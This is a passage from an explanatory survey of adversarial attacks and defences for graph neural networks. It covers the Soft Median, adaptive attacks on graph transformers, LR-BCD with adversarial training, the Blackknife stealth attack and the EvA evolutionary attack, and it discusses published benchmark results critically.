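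### The Soft Median and its breakdown point

Geisler and colleagues designed the Soft Median as a defence that could run on large graphs. In a GCN's weighted sum, one unusual neighbour can have a large effect. The Soft Median first computes the median of each vector component over the neighbours. It then takes a weighted average in which vectors far from this median count less. If c_i is the distance of vector x_i from the median and d is the number of components, the result is

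Σ_i s_i x_i, where s = softmax( −c / (T√d) ).

The temperature T controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. As T approaches zero, the result approaches the neighbour closest to the median, and as T grows, it approaches the mean. A GNN also multiplies these weights by the edge weights.

The breakdown point of such an average is the smallest fraction of its inputs that an attacker must replace to move the result arbitrarily far. One input is enough for a mean, while the Soft Median has a breakdown point of about one half, the best possible value. The next table shows why a high breakdown point does not prove that a model is robust. In this example, five neighbours each send one number, the temperature is 0.5, and a positive result means that the model predicts databases.

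| Numbers from the neighbours | Mean | Soft Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1, −1000 | −200 | −0.96 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 | −0.20 | −0.98 |

Replacing a single neighbour changes the prediction under both methods, although one in five is well below the breakdown point. The Soft Median only limits how far the result moves, and an attacker needs only a small move across the decision boundary. An attacker who can only change links usually can't create a value like −1000, because the values come from existing nodes.

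The breakdown point is also the same for every finite temperature. With T = 100, the Soft Median of the first row is 0.21, almost the same as the mean. Geisler and colleagues found that larger graphs needed higher temperatures, so the defence can move closer to an ordinary average without changing its breakdown point. They acknowledged that a good breakdown point does not prove adversarial robustness.

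Their own experiments show how much measured robustness depends on the attack. The table gives accuracy on Cora ML with an attack budget of 10% of the edges. The Soft Median model includes GDC, which spreads information over a wider neighbourhood, so the middle row shows the accuracy with GDC alone.

| Model | No attack | GR-BCD, transferred | GR-BCD, direct | PR-BCD, transferred | PR-BCD, direct |
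|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7% | 62.2% | 61.9% | 64.5% | 63.5% |
| GDC | 84.2% | 67.7% | 70.3% | 67.4% | 64.5% |
| Soft Median GDC | 82.4% | 76.5% | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.0% |

For the GCN, the transferred and direct attacks are of the same kind, so the differences of up to one point roughly indicate how much results vary between experiments. Attacking the Soft Median model directly with PR-BCD nearly doubled its loss of accuracy, from 7.2 to 13.4 points. Its lead over the GCN shrank from 10.7 to 5.5 points, and GDC alone accounts for about one point of the remaining lead.

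Under direct PR-BCD attacks, the Soft Median's remaining lead was only 0.4 points at a budget of 1% but 13.7 points at 25%. It still helped in these experiments, mainly against large attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues later reduced its measured robustness further with their own attacks.

A direct attack can also be weak if its optimiser does not suit the model. Direct GR-BCD did less damage to GDC than flips transferred from a GCN. It was also 5.9 points weaker than PR-BCD against the Soft Median model, although slightly stronger against the GCN. Geisler and colleagues concluded that gradients on the clean graph are a good guide to useful flips for a GCN but not for the other two models. GR-BCD is therefore less effective on those models because it rarely reverses a flip, though its different loss may also contribute.

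### Fractional edges in graph transformers

Gradient attacks face a similar obstacle in graph transformers. Attention in these models lets every node receive information from every other node, with learned weights, whether or not they are linked. Many of these models therefore represent the links in other ways. Positional encodings add information about a node's place in the graph to its features, and attention biases raise or lower the attention between two nodes depending on how they are connected.

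In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) designed adaptive attacks for five graph transformers. One of them, Graphormer, learns a vector z_k for nodes with k links and a bias b_s for pairs of nodes s steps apart, where k and s are whole numbers. During PGD or PR-BCD, however, a node can have a fractional number of links, such as 1.5, and Graphormer has no vector for such a node.

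The attacker has to build a replacement model that accepts fractional edges. Foth and colleagues set three requirements for it: it must give the same predictions as the original on every real graph, change continuously between real graphs, and not need much more time or memory. For the degree encoding, they interpolated between the two nearest vectors:

z = (1 − η) · z_k + η · z_{k+1},

where k is the number of links rounded down and η is the remainder. A node with 1.5 links gets the average of z₁ and z₂.

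A path through an unlikely edge should count as long, so the replacement model gives an edge of weight w a length of 1/w. It then finds the shortest path with these lengths and interpolates between the biases for the two nearest whole distances. An edge of weight 1 has length 1, as in the original graph, and an edge of weight 0 is infinitely long, so it has no effect.

In the six-paper graph, papers 1 and 3 are two steps apart through paper 2. If an attacker adds a link between them with a weight of 0.8, its length is 1.25, and the bias for this pair becomes 0.75 · b₁ + 0.25 · b₂. With a weight of 0.4, the link's length is 2.5, so the old path is still shorter and the bias stays at b₂. The distance bias therefore gives the attacker no gradient for this link until its weight exceeds 0.5, and PR-BCD starts new flips at weights near zero. The degree encoding changes as soon as the weight does,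 so it still gives the attacker some information.

The other models need different replacements. SAN treats linked and unlinked pairs separately, so the attacker adds ln w to the attention scores for links and ln(1 − w) to those for missing links. After the softmax, each pair counts in proportion to how likely it is to be linked or unlinked. SAN and GPS also use eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph, which cause the same instability as in SVD-GCN. Foth and colleagues handled this similarly, by approximating how a small change in the graph alters the original eigenvectors. GRIT uses random-walk probabilities, which already work with fractional edges.

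### How robust the transformers were

Foth and colleagues ran PR-BCD on these replacement models and measured accuracy on the original ones. The next table covers CLUSTER, a synthetic dataset in which a model must assign each node to one of six groups after seeing one labelled node per group. The attack used a budget of 1% of the edges and the tanh margin loss. The ranges span versions of the attack that used gradients through different parts of the model. In the last two columns, the attacker could not change the links of labelled nodes.

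| Model | No attack | Random | Adaptive | Random, restricted | Adaptive, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | 77.9% | 66.5% | 46.8–52.6% | 70.3% | 60.0–68.5% |
| GRIT | 79.0% | 69.1% | 44.1–49.5% | 72.3% | 65.3–66.5% |
| SAN | 76.1% | 65.7% | 53.9–57.1% | 68.9% | 62.9–67.3% |

Most of the flips in the unrestricted attack involved labelled nodes, so much of the damage occurs because the task depends on six nodes. The restricted attacks were much weaker but still beat the random baseline. Using more of the replacements at once did not always help, and Foth and colleagues suggest trying them separately.

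They also attacked models that detect fake news from the way it spreads. Each graph is a tree of users who shared one article, and the attacker attaches users from other trees. The model makes one prediction per graph, and each graph has its own budget, so the attacker need not divide flips among targets. With two classes, their loss is the logit margin with its sign reversed, as in Nettack. On a dataset of celebrity news, a budget of 10% reduced Graphormer's accuracy from 98% to 38%, while the random baseline reduced it to 61.5%.

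SAN looked much more robust on the same dataset, but this result is less certain. The gradient attacks lowered its accuracy only to between 89.5% and 94%, while the random baseline lowered it further, to 87.5%. On a dataset of Reddit discussions, flips transferred from a GCN also did more damage to SAN than the adaptive attack. Adapting the attack to SAN's architecture was not enough to make it effective, perhaps because the eigenvector approximation gave noisy gradients, so a better attack might show SAN to be considerably less robust.

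Neither transformers nor message-passing models were consistently more robust in the experiments. At small budgets on CLUSTER, all five transformers were more robust than the message-passing models, but on the fake-news datasets a GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers. On the celebrity-news dataset, flips designed for one transformer usually worked better on another transformer than flips designed for a GCN did, and sometimes better than the adaptive attack.

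## LR-BCD: limits on each node and adversarial training

The global attacks described so far limit the total number of flips but not how many fall on one node. On Cora ML, a budget of 5% of the edges is 399 flips, while most nodes have only one or two links. An attacker can therefore replace the whole neighbourhood of many nodes. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* reports that PR-BCD did this when attacking a GCN on this graph. With budgets of 10% and 25%, most of the nodes it caused the GCN to misclassify received more flips than they had original links.

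Such changes may alter a node's correct label as well as the model's prediction. Paper 1 in the six-paper graph contains both "query" and "neuron", and its only link is to a databases paper. If an attacker deletes that link and adds links to papers 5 and 6, all the evidence from the links points to neural networks, and a model that then changes its prediction may be correct.

### How often a budget is enough to change the true label

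In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) measured how often this can happen. Nobody knows the correct label of a real paper after an attacker has changed its links, so they generated synthetic graphs from a known probability model. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes are linked with probability 0.63% if they belong to the same class and 0.15% otherwise, which matches Cora. Each node also has 21 random features, and the feature means of the two classes are K standard deviations apart.

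Because the probabilities are known, one can calculate which class is more likely for any node, given its features and links. The Bayes classifier always picks that class, and no classifier can do better, so Gosch and colleagues treated its answer as the true label.

Each link to a class multiplies the odds of that class by 0.63/0.15 = 4.2, which adds ln 4.2 = 1.44 to the log-odds. The features add K²/2 on average in favour of the right class. If K = 1 and a node has three links to its own class and one to the other, the log-odds are 2 × 1.44 + 0.5 = 3.37. Two new links to the other class reduce them to 0.50, and a third makes them negative, so the other class becomes more likely. If K = 5, the features alone contribute 12.5, and it takes 11 new links to make the same node's log-odds negative.

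The table gives the accuracy of the Bayes classifier and the percentage of nodes whose true label changes when an attacker adds links to the other class. In the last two columns, the attacker adds as many links as the node's degree, or two more.

| K | Accuracy, features only | Accuracy, with links | 1 link | 3 links | Degree | Degree + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
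| 2 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 28.8% | 39.6% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

The Nettack experiments set the attack budget at the target node's degree plus two. When links matter for the task, this budget is enough to change the true label of most nodes. But a model may fail well before the label changes, so it doesn't follow that most successful attacks change the true label. Nettack's degree test doesn't prevent label changes. Gosch and colleagues point out that repeatedly swapping the endpoints of two links can rewire an entire graph and still pass the test.

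A model can also make the opposite mistake and keep its old prediction after the true label has changed, which Gosch and colleagues call over-robustness. A network that ignores the links is the extreme case, because no structural attack can change its predictions. Gosch and colleagues calculated how much of a model's measured robustness lies beyond the point where the label changes. For a GCN with K = 0.5 and a budget equal to the node's degree, the share was 30.3% under a weak attack that links the target to the most similar nodes of the other class, and 11.4% under Nettack.

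Label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the links, reduced the first figure to 20.9% without lowering test accuracy. Here it started from the GCN's predictions for nodes without labels.

The evidence from real graphs is less direct because they have no Bayes classifier to compare with. On Cora ML, the typical node with a single link kept its prediction through more than ten changes from a weak attack, which suggests over-robustness but does not prove it. On the synthetic graphs, accounting for label changes barely changed the ranking of models under strong attacks but sometimes changed it noticeably under weak ones.

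### How LR-BCD enforces the limits

Locally constrained randomised block coordinate descent (LR-BCD) extends PR-BCD with a limit for each node. The attacker must satisfy

Σ_{u<v} P_uv ≤ Δ and Σ_v P_uv ≤ Δ_u for every node u,

where Δ_u is the node's local budget. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* sets it to half the node's degree, rounded down, or a quarter on ogbn-arXiv. A node with one link therefore has a local budget of zero, and the attacker can influence it only through other nodes.

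PR-BCD meets its global budget by subtracting the same number η from every flip. This no longer works when each flip also counts towards the limits of two nodes, and finding the closest point that satisfies all the limits is a hard problem. LR-BCD instead sorts the flips in the block by their score after the gradient step and goes through them from the highest down:

1. Clip the score to the range from 0 to 1 to get the flip's weight.
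2. Stop if the weight is zero or exceeds what remains of the global budget.
3. Skip the flip if either endpoint has too little of its local budget left.
4. Otherwise accept the flip and subtract its weight from the global budget and both local budgets.

Suppose Δ = 2, nodes a and c have local budgets of 1, and nodes b and d have local budgets of 2. There are four candidate flips.

| Flip | Score | Weight | Global budget left | Local budgets left | Decision |
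|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a–b | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | a: 1.0, b: 2.0 | accept |
| a–c | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | a: 0, c: 1.0 | skip |
| c–d | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | c: 1.0, d: 2.0 | accept |
| b–d | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | b: 1.0, d: 1.3 | stop |

PR-BCD would subtract η = 0.3 and get weights of 1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. These add up to 2, but node a would total 1.5, which is over its limit. After the last epoch, LR-BCD repeats the procedure with a weight of 1 for every flip. In the example it would again accept a–b and c–d, which now use up the global budget exactly. The attacker doesn't need to draw random graphs at the end, and the projection takes about as much time and memory as PR-BCD's.

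LR-BCD could be weaker than PR-BCD because of the limits themselves or because its greedy projection may miss the best combination of flips. To separate the two, the researchers ran LR-BCD on Cora ML with unlimited local budgets. It did about as much damage as PR-BCD, so the limits explain most of the difference between the attacks. The limits hardly mattered at a budget of 5%, where a GCN had 66.0% accuracy under LR-BCD and 66.2% under PR-BCD. At 25%, its accuracy was 48.5% under LR-BCD and 38.0% under PR-BCD. Akhondzadeh and colleagues later added a similar projection to EvA, the evolutionary attack covered in the next section, and found that even without it, EvA exceeded the local limits less often than PR-BCD.

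No general rule exists for choosing the local budgets. In the synthetic graphs with K = 1, adding a single link changed the true label of 9.1% of nodes, so a limit of half of each node's degree probably reduces such label changes without eliminating them.

### Perfect robustness by memorising the graph

The researchers developed LR-BCD mainly for adversarial training. Xu and colleagues had reported gains from training on graphs attacked with PGD, but in the transductive setting, where the training graph already contains the clean test nodes.

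*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* proves that this setting has a trivial solution. A defender can store the clean training graph with any trained GNN and use it in place of any altered graph at prediction time. The model then keeps its clean accuracy no matter how an attacker changes the links. If the original GNN had the lowest possible error on the clean graph, the combined model is an optimal solution to the adversarial training problem, although it has learned nothing about attacks.

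Real models can come close to this solution through self-training, in which a second model trains on the true labels and a first model's pseudo-labels. In the transductive setting, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, so the pseudo-labels pass on information from the clean test graph. When the researchers trained a GCN on Cora with and without each component, most of the gain in robustness came from self-training. Adversarial training alone sometimes made the model less robust.

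After self-training and adversarial training on Cora, a more flexible model called GPRGNN had an accuracy of 82.0% on the clean graph and 81.4% after PR-BCD had made as many flips as the graph has edges. The model had memorised which features went with which pseudo-label, so its predictions hardly depended on the links.

The inductive setup prevents this by removing the validation and test nodes, with all their links, before training. On the small graphs, the researchers used 20 labelled nodes per class for training, another 20 for validation, and 10% of all nodes for testing. The remaining nodes stayed in the training graph without labels. The researchers added the test nodes only for the final evaluation, so a stored copy of the training graph would not contain them. Self-training is also fair in this setup because no test node gets a pseudo-label.

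### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training looks for parameters that work well on the worst graph within the budget:

minimise over θ the maximum over allowed P of L( f_θ(A ⊕ P, X), y ).

The inner maximisation is an attack and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. The researchers kept the schedule of Xu and colleagues, with 20 attack steps before each update of θ, but replaced PGD with PR-BCD or LR-BCD. They trained on the clean graph for the first ten epochs. In every epoch, they attacked the validation nodes, and they kept the parameters with the lowest loss under attack. They used the tanh margin as the training loss, as in the attacks.

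What a model can learn from this depends on its architecture. A GCN always averages over neighbours in the same way, but GPRGNN learns how much weight to give to information from each distance. If H holds the class scores that a small network computes from each node's own features, its output is

softmax( γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + γ₂Â²H + … + γ₁₀Â¹⁰H ).

The model learns the coefficients γ, which define a graph filter. If only γ₀ differs from zero, the model ignores the links altogether.

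The next table gives accuracy on Citeseer with a training budget of 20%. Adversarial training always includes self-training here. The test budgets are percentages of the attacked nodes' edges, counted as half the sum of those nodes' degrees, so they allow far fewer flips than the same percentages of all edges in the graph.

| Model and training | Clean | LR-BCD, 10% | PR-BCD, 10% | LR-BCD, 25% | PR-BCD, 25% |
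|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary | 72.0% | 54.7% | 51.7% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
| GCN, self-training | 73.1% | 61.1% | 56.8% | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| GCN, adversarial (LR-BCD) | 71.8% | 62.5% | 57.6% | 56.2% | 46.1% |
| Soft Median GDC, ordinary | 72.9% | 64.2% | 61.0% | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| GAT, adversarial (PR-BCD) | 73.1% | 63.6% | 64.9% | 55.6% | 59.8% |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 74.2% | 58.9% | 55.3% | 50.8% | 45.9% |
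| GPRGNN, self-training | 73.7% | 67.9% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 57.6% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial (LR-BCD) | 73.7% | 70.4% | 65.3% | 70.1% | 60.9% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial (PR-BCD) | 72.6% | 69.7% | 67.6% | 68.5% | 64.3% |

Under LR-BCD with a 25% budget, GPRGNN with adversarial training beats the ordinary GCN by 24.8 points. The change of architecture accounts for 5.5 points, self-training for 12.9 and adversarial training for only 6.4. These results are averages over three random splits and vary by several points, but results on other graphs also show that the benefit of adversarial training depends on the filter. Under PR-BCD with a 25% budget, adversarial training with PR-BCD raised the accuracy of a self-trained GPRGNN by 5.5 to 18.0 points on Cora, Cora ML, Citeseer and PubMed. For a self-trained GCN, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 2.4.

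GAT had 59.8% accuracy under PR-BCD and 55.6% under LR-BCD. Every graph that satisfies LR-BCD's local limits also satisfies PR-BCD's global limit, so PR-BCD missed more damaging graphs that were within its budget. Both attacks used the same loss, so the difference probably comes from the projection.

The researchers' conclusion that a model is most robust to the attack used in its training holds for GPRGNN on Citeseer, but not on Cora, Cora ML or PubMed. On those three datasets, training with PR-BCD gave better results at both budgets even when the test attack was LR-BCD, possibly because the models relied less on the links. After training with PR-BCD, which has no local limits, the largest coefficients were γ₀ and γ₂, which mostly carry a node's own information, and the odd coefficients were close to zero. The filter changed from emphasising what linked nodes have in common to emphasising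 how they differ. With local limits, the filter kept its original emphasis and still used the links. Local limits therefore help to preserve a useful GNN, although they do not always give the highest accuracy under attack.

Adversarial training also improved certified robustness, which the researchers measured with randomised smoothing. This method takes a majority vote over many randomly altered copies of the graph and can prove that small changes won't alter the vote. On Citeseer, an ordinary GCN was correct and provably robust to three added edges for 1.7% of nodes, compared with 69.1% for GPRGNN trained with LR-BCD. Part of this gap arises because the random alterations themselves reduce the GCN's accuracy, which was only 38.3% under smoothing before any attack.

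Block-wise attacks make adversarial training possible on ogbn-arXiv, where it took less than 20 GB of memory and about 10 seconds per epoch. But the benefit was small. With a test budget of 10%, training with LR-BCD raised GPRGNN's accuracy from 52.3% to 53.5% under LR-BCD attacks but lowered it from 50.3% to 48.4% under PR-BCD attacks. All training nodes in this dataset have labels, so self-training could not help.

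### Stealth as a term in the loss

LR-BCD never makes a flip that breaks a limit, however much damage the flip would do. An attacker can instead subtract a penalty for conspicuous changes from the loss. *Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in an evasion attack on heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of nodes and links. In a graph of movies, actors and directors, for example, the model predicts each movie's genre.

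The attacker sees only the target nodes' links and true labels, and the features of their current and possible new neighbours. The attacker never queries the victim model and instead trains a surrogate model on this information. Each change deletes one of the target's links and adds another of the same type. This hard limit keeps the target's number of links of each type unchanged. The target's true label can still change, though, because a few such changes can replace most of the neighbours of a node with few links.

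The attacker chooses the changes with projected gradient steps on fractional weights, and maximises

J + λ₁R − λ₂C.

J is the logit gap that Nettack also uses. R is the probability that a subgraph is unaltered, as estimated by a classifier that detects altered subgraphs. C measures the drop in feature similarity between the target and its neighbours when new neighbours replace old ones. The attack alternates between improving its changes and retraining the classifier to recognise them.

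Suppose one change raises J by 0.5 but has a similarity shortfall of 0.3, while another raises J by 0.3 with no shortfall. If we leave out R and set λ₂ to 0.5, the first change scores 0.35 and the second 0.30, so the attacker chooses the first, even though it is more conspicuous. If λ₂ is 1, the first scores 0.20, so the attacker chooses the second and gives up 0.2 of the logit gap to stay hidden. A hard limit on similarity would rule out the first change no matter how much it raised J.

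The table shows how often three such changes per target caused HGT, a transformer for heterogeneous graphs, to make a wrong prediction. The filter removes added links between dissimilar nodes, and the detector is a separate classifier that the attacker did not train against.

| Dataset | No defence | Similarity filter | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM (papers) | 84.3% | 83.3% | 64.7% |
| DBLP (authors) | 69.0% | 68.2% | 51.0% |
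| IMDB (movies) | 63.0% | 54.2% | 44.8% |

The detector still lowered the success rate by 18 to 20 points, but it was much more effective against GHAttack, an earlier attack whose description in this comparison includes no stealth terms. GHAttack's success rate on DBLP fell from 59.2% to 6.2%. When Gao and colleagues removed the classifier term, a detector built to recognise rewiring caught more of the attacks on all three datasets. Removing the similarity term made a large difference only on IMDB. One reason may be that another hard limit restricted the attacker's choice of new neighbours to the 5% of candidates most similar to the target's existing ones.

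Stealth reduced attack success most clearly on IMDB, where the success rate fell as λ₂ rose from 0 to 15. On DBLP, attacks also generally succeeded more often with smaller weights for the two terms, but the relationship was irregular. With some larger weights, the attack hid its changes better but succeeded less often, and an attack that evaded the detector well did not necessarily mislead the victim model often.

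## EvA: searching without a surrogate loss

Gradient-based attackers need a surrogate loss because accuracy has no useful gradient. An attacker can avoid the surrogate by running the model on different altered graphs and comparing the number of mistakes on each. EvA, short for evolutionary attack, is an evasion attack that does this. The attacker keeps a large collection of possible attacks, scores each one by the model's accuracy, and combines the best ones into new attacks. Akhondzadeh and colleagues released EvA in 2025 and published a later version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

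EvA is a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. Dai, Li and colleagues had already used a genetic algorithm to attack GNNs in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018), with the model's loss as the score. Gradient-based attacks soon did better, and researchers largely dropped the approach. Akhondzadeh and colleagues argue that the earlier algorithm did worse because of that loss and the way it made random changes.

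### How the search works

Each possible attack, or candidate, is a list of as many flips as the budget allows. To store each flip as a single number, the attacker numbers all pairs of nodes row by row. The six-paper graph has 15 pairs, with 1–2 as number 1, 1–5 as number 4 and 2–5 as number 8, so the list (4, 8) means adding the links 1–5 and 2–5. The list's length keeps the attack within budget, so no projection is needed.

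With the settings used in most of the experiments, the attack runs as follows.

1. Draw 1,024 random candidates.
2. Run the model on each altered graph and measure its accuracy on the attacked nodes. This is the candidate's fitness, and lower accuracy is better.
3. Copy the best candidates into the next generation.
4. Choose parents for the remaining places by tournament: draw two candidates at random and take the fitter one.
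5. Cross two parents by cutting their lists at the same 30 random positions and taking the pieces alternately from each parent.
6. Mutate the result by replacing each flip with a new random one with probability 1%.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for 500 generations.

Crossover lets the attacker combine partial successes. Suppose two parent lists have four flips each. The first two flips of one parent cause three errors, and the last two flips of the other cause two errors elsewhere in the graph. A cut in the middle can produce a child that causes all five errors. It can also produce a child with the two useless halves, but that child will probably lose its next tournament.

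Every candidate is a real graph, so EvA has no relaxation error. The fitness also accounts for interactions between flips, which a gradient computed one edge at a time leaves out. For each node they examined on Cora ML, Akhondzadeh and colleagues found several pairs of flips that change the loss in one direction when made separately and in the opposite direction when made together.

Many random mutations flip pairs that have little or no effect on the attacked nodes. EvA therefore requires every new flip to involve at least one attacked node. On Cora ML, where the attacked test set is 10% of the nodes, this leaves about 750,000 of the 3.9 million pairs. The attacked node must also be one that the candidate has not yet caused the model to misclassify. A misclassified node can still be the other end of the new link, because the link may cause the model to misclassify the attacked node it connects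 to. Akhondzadeh and colleagues call this adaptive targeted mutation.

The lists take little memory. The budget here is 5% of the edges that touch attacked nodes, or roughly 76 flips on Cora ML. A population of 1,024 lists then holds about 78,000 numbers, while storing a yes-or-no entry for every node pair in every candidate would take four billion entries.

Testing the candidates takes much more memory. The attacker combines the 1,024 altered graphs into one large graph, with no links between the copies, so that the model can classify all of them in a single run. For Cora ML, the combined graph has 2.9 million nodes, more than the Products graph. An attacker with less memory can test fewer copies at a time, but the attack then takes longer. The claim that EvA's memory use grows only linearly with the budget is therefore true of the lists but not of the complete attack.

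### Accuracy, margin and cross-entropy as fitness

Akhondzadeh and colleagues started from their own faster version of the 2018 algorithm, which uses cross-entropy as its fitness, and changed the mutation and the fitness separately. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on Cora ML at each budget. Without an attack, the accuracy is 81.07%.

| Search | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 baseline | 80.71% | 78.86% | 76.86% | 75.08% |
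| Better mutation | 78.50% | 72.52% | 68.75% | 65.33% |
| Accuracy as fitness | 75.08% | 54.02% | 48.32% | 44.41% |
| Both (EvA) | 74.80% | 52.95% | 41.99% | 37.65% |

At a budget of 5%, using accuracy instead of cross-entropy as the fitness lowers the model's accuracy by a further 24.8 points with the old mutation and 19.6 with the new one. Switching from the old mutation to the new one lowers accuracy by a further 6.3 points under cross-entropy but only 1.1 under accuracy. The new mutation helps more at larger budgets, perhaps because the model then misclassifies more nodes and excluding them saves more flips.

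Another table in the same paper has numbers nearly identical to those in the second row, but lists them as the 2018 baseline's results. If that table is right, the 2018 algorithm was stronger than the first row suggests, and we don't know how much the new mutation helps under cross-entropy. Changing the fitness function would still account for at least 18 points at a budget of 5%.

Cross-entropy was by far the weakest fitness function in the experiments. As in gradient attacks, it rewards making wrong predictions more wrong, so a candidate can win a tournament without causing any new errors. The tanh margin did nearly as well as accuracy, which was slightly better when many nodes were attacked. An attacker therefore loses little by using a well-chosen surrogate, even though the search doesn't need one.

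### The gap to PR-BCD

The next table compares EvA with PR-BCD, which used the tanh margin, 500 epochs with blocks of 500,000 pairs, and 100 more epochs of fine-tuning. All rows except the last use the inductive setting.

| Victim | EvA, 5% | PR-BCD, 5% | EvA, 10% | PR-BCD, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora ML | 52.95% | 66.48% | 41.99% | 58.51% |
| GAT, Cora ML | 40.99% | 58.58% | 15.30% | 49.61% |
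| GCN, Citeseer | 72.74% | 80.95% | 58.33% | 74.29% |
| GCN, PubMed | 56.15% | 64.16% | 42.93% | 55.54% |
| GCN, Cora ML, transductive | 65.68% | 71.85% | 60.49% | 65.49% |

Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that EvA leads by about 11 points on average. Against the GCN on Cora ML, a 5% budget caused roughly one new error per flip. At that budget, many models, including some defended ones, already did worse than a network that ignores the links.

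The surrogate loss can explain only a small part of the gap, because PR-BCD already used the tanh margin and EvA does almost as well with that loss as with accuracy. The restriction to attacked nodes does not explain the gap either, because in the ablation, the search with accuracy as its fitness and the old mutation reached 54.02%, still 12.5 points below PR-BCD. Akhondzadeh and colleagues suggest that a varied population can escape local optima where a gradient search gets stuck. They did not test this directly, and PR-BCD's relaxation error is another possible cause.

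The search also depends on its fitness function. With cross-entropy, even the improved genetic algorithm left the GCN's accuracy at 72.52%, six points higher than PR-BCD with the tanh margin did. The experiments therefore suggest that an attack's strength depends on both the loss and the optimiser.

The flips give some idea of what PR-BCD misses. On average over ten runs with a 10% budget, both attacks mostly connected nodes with few links, but EvA used more of its budget than PR-BCD on well-connected nodes and on nodes with large margins. Geisler and colleagues proved that attacking the nodes with the smallest margins is optimal, but their proof assumed that flips affect separate nodes. When one flip can affect several nodes, a confident node may be worth attacking because the same flip may also cause its neighbours to be misclassified.

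EvA does not lead in every setting. In the transductive setting with a budget of 20%, PR-BCD lowered the GCN's accuracy to 56.07% and EvA only to 57.41%. EvA's local version, which has limits on each node and ranks flips by how many candidates contain them, was much stronger than LR-BCD on Cora ML, where it lowered accuracy to 56.09% at a 10% budget, compared with 64.41% for LR-BCD. On PubMed it was weaker than LR-BCD at budgets of 10% and above, and at 20% it lowered accuracy to 60.54% while LR-BCD reached 54.07%. Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe their local attack as consistently better, which their PubMed results contradict. They do mention that on PubMed, enforcing the limits removes so many flips from each candidate that the random replacements disturb the search.

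Adversarial training with a 20% budget gave little protection against EvA. Under a 5% attack, the GCN's accuracy rose from 52.95% to 56.30% after training with LR-BCD, 57.44% with PR-BCD and 57.94% with EvA itself. GPRGNN, which learns how much weight to give each node's neighbours, gained more. Its accuracy rose from 51.53% to 63.42% after training with LR-BCD, but only to 60.85% with EvA, even though EvA was the strongest attack.

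### The price in computation and queries

EvA tests 1,024 graphs in each of 500 generations, or about 512,000 in total. PR-BCD runs the model 600 times, although each run also requires a gradient computation. Stacking graphs brings EvA's number of runs close to PR-BCD's, but each run then processes up to 1,024 graphs. Any advantage EvA has over PR-BCD may therefore come from testing more graphs rather than from a better search method.

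Akhondzadeh and colleagues answered this on the PubMed graph by varying the time and memory given to both attacks. The two did about equally well when run for up to about a minute. With more time or memory, EvA kept improving, especially with a larger population, while PR-BCD hardly changed with more epochs or with blocks of up to four million pairs. EvA's advantage therefore comes mainly from being able to use extra computation. An attacker could also use the extra time to restart PR-BCD from many random blocks and keep the best result, which is not equivalent to a longer run or a larger block.

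Half a million evaluations on one GPU may be acceptable when measuring robustness, because the aim is to get as close as possible to the worst case. They are a serious obstacle for a real black-box attacker, who would have to submit hundreds of thousands of altered graphs to the victim's system and know the true labels to score its predictions. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that so many runs can be unrealistic and leave a version with fewer queries to future work.

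### Divide and conquer on ogbn-arXiv

On a large graph, the lists become long and the search less effective. EvA's divide-and-conquer version splits the attacked nodes into groups and attacks one group at a time. Each group gets a share of the budget in proportion to its edges, and each search starts from the graph the earlier searches altered. If there are N possible flips and the budget Δ splits into Δ₁ and Δ₂, the number of lists to search falls from N^Δ to N^Δ₁ + N^Δ₂. With ten possible flips and a budget of four split evenly, the number falls from 10,000 to 200.

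Shorter lists also make mutation more selective. A 10% budget for all the test nodes of ogbn-arXiv is very roughly 58,000 flips, so a mutation rate of 1% would replace about 580 at once, and the few useful changes would be lost among the rest. For a group of 500 nodes, the list has around 700 flips, and mutation replaces about seven. But the search for one group ignores later groups. Dividing the nodes did not help on the small Cora ML graph.

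Akhondzadeh and colleagues used 98 groups of 500 nodes on ogbn-arXiv, with 45 candidates and 300 generations per group. The table shows the accuracy of a GCN after each attack. The original 2018 algorithm ran out of memory, so its figures come from a version with the compact lists.

| Budget | 2018 baseline | EvA | EvA, divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.79% | 66.86% | 61.08% |
| 2% | 69.56% | 66.80% | 56.31% |
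| 5% | 68.81% | 65.18% | 51.60% |
| 10% | 67.77% | 63.51% | 47.56% |

Dividing the nodes strengthens the attack by 16 points at a budget of 10%. Without this division, EvA has no clear advantage on this graph. At a 1% budget, PR-BCD lowers accuracy to 66.27%, slightly below EvA's 66.86%.

Divide and conquer also made PR-BCD much stronger when Akhondzadeh and colleagues used it to attack the groups one at a time, with blocks of three million pairs. EvA with divide and conquer still did more damage. Ordinary PR-BCD was weaker than both, even with blocks of ten million pairs, the largest that fitted in memory. Comparing EvA with divide and conquer to ordinary PR-BCD therefore overstates how much the genetic search contributes on a large graph.

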